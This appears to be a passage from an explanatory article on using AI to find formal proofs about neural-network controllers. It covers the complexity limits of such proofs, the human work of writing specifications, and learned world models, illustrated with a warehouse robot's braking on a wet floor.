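AI can also find proofs of difficult mathematical statements. Ammann notes that in 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote Lean proofs for International Mathematical Olympiad problems and scored high enough for a silver medal. This ability could help engineers find the barrier and Lyapunov functions that closed-loop proofs need. However, Olympiad problems come with an exact statement and have proofs short enough for a student to write down.

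A true property of a neural network may have no short proof. A counterexample is always easy to check, but a proof must show that no counterexample exists. If every true property of a ReLU network had a short proof, the problem classes NP and coNP would be the same, and nearly all computer scientists believe they are different. For the worst networks, then, even the shortest proof is probably too long to be practical. AI can find short proofs where they exist, and it can help design networks and programs that have them.

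Stating the property remains largely a human task. AI can suggest specifications, look for gaps in them and construct cases where two versions differ. But it can't settle how much risk the public should accept or whether a misleading photograph counts as harm. Ammann expects people to spend more effort checking specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the search for proofs.

Modelling the world also takes more than reasoning. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents learn models of their surroundings that verifiers can analyse and whose errors engineers can measure. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, surveys 163 works on the safety of learned world models and warns that accurate predictions alone don't make them safe. A learned model of the warehouse could predict the robot's braking distance well on average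 but overestimate the grip on a wet patch near the loading door, so an engineer would still have to test the brakes there.
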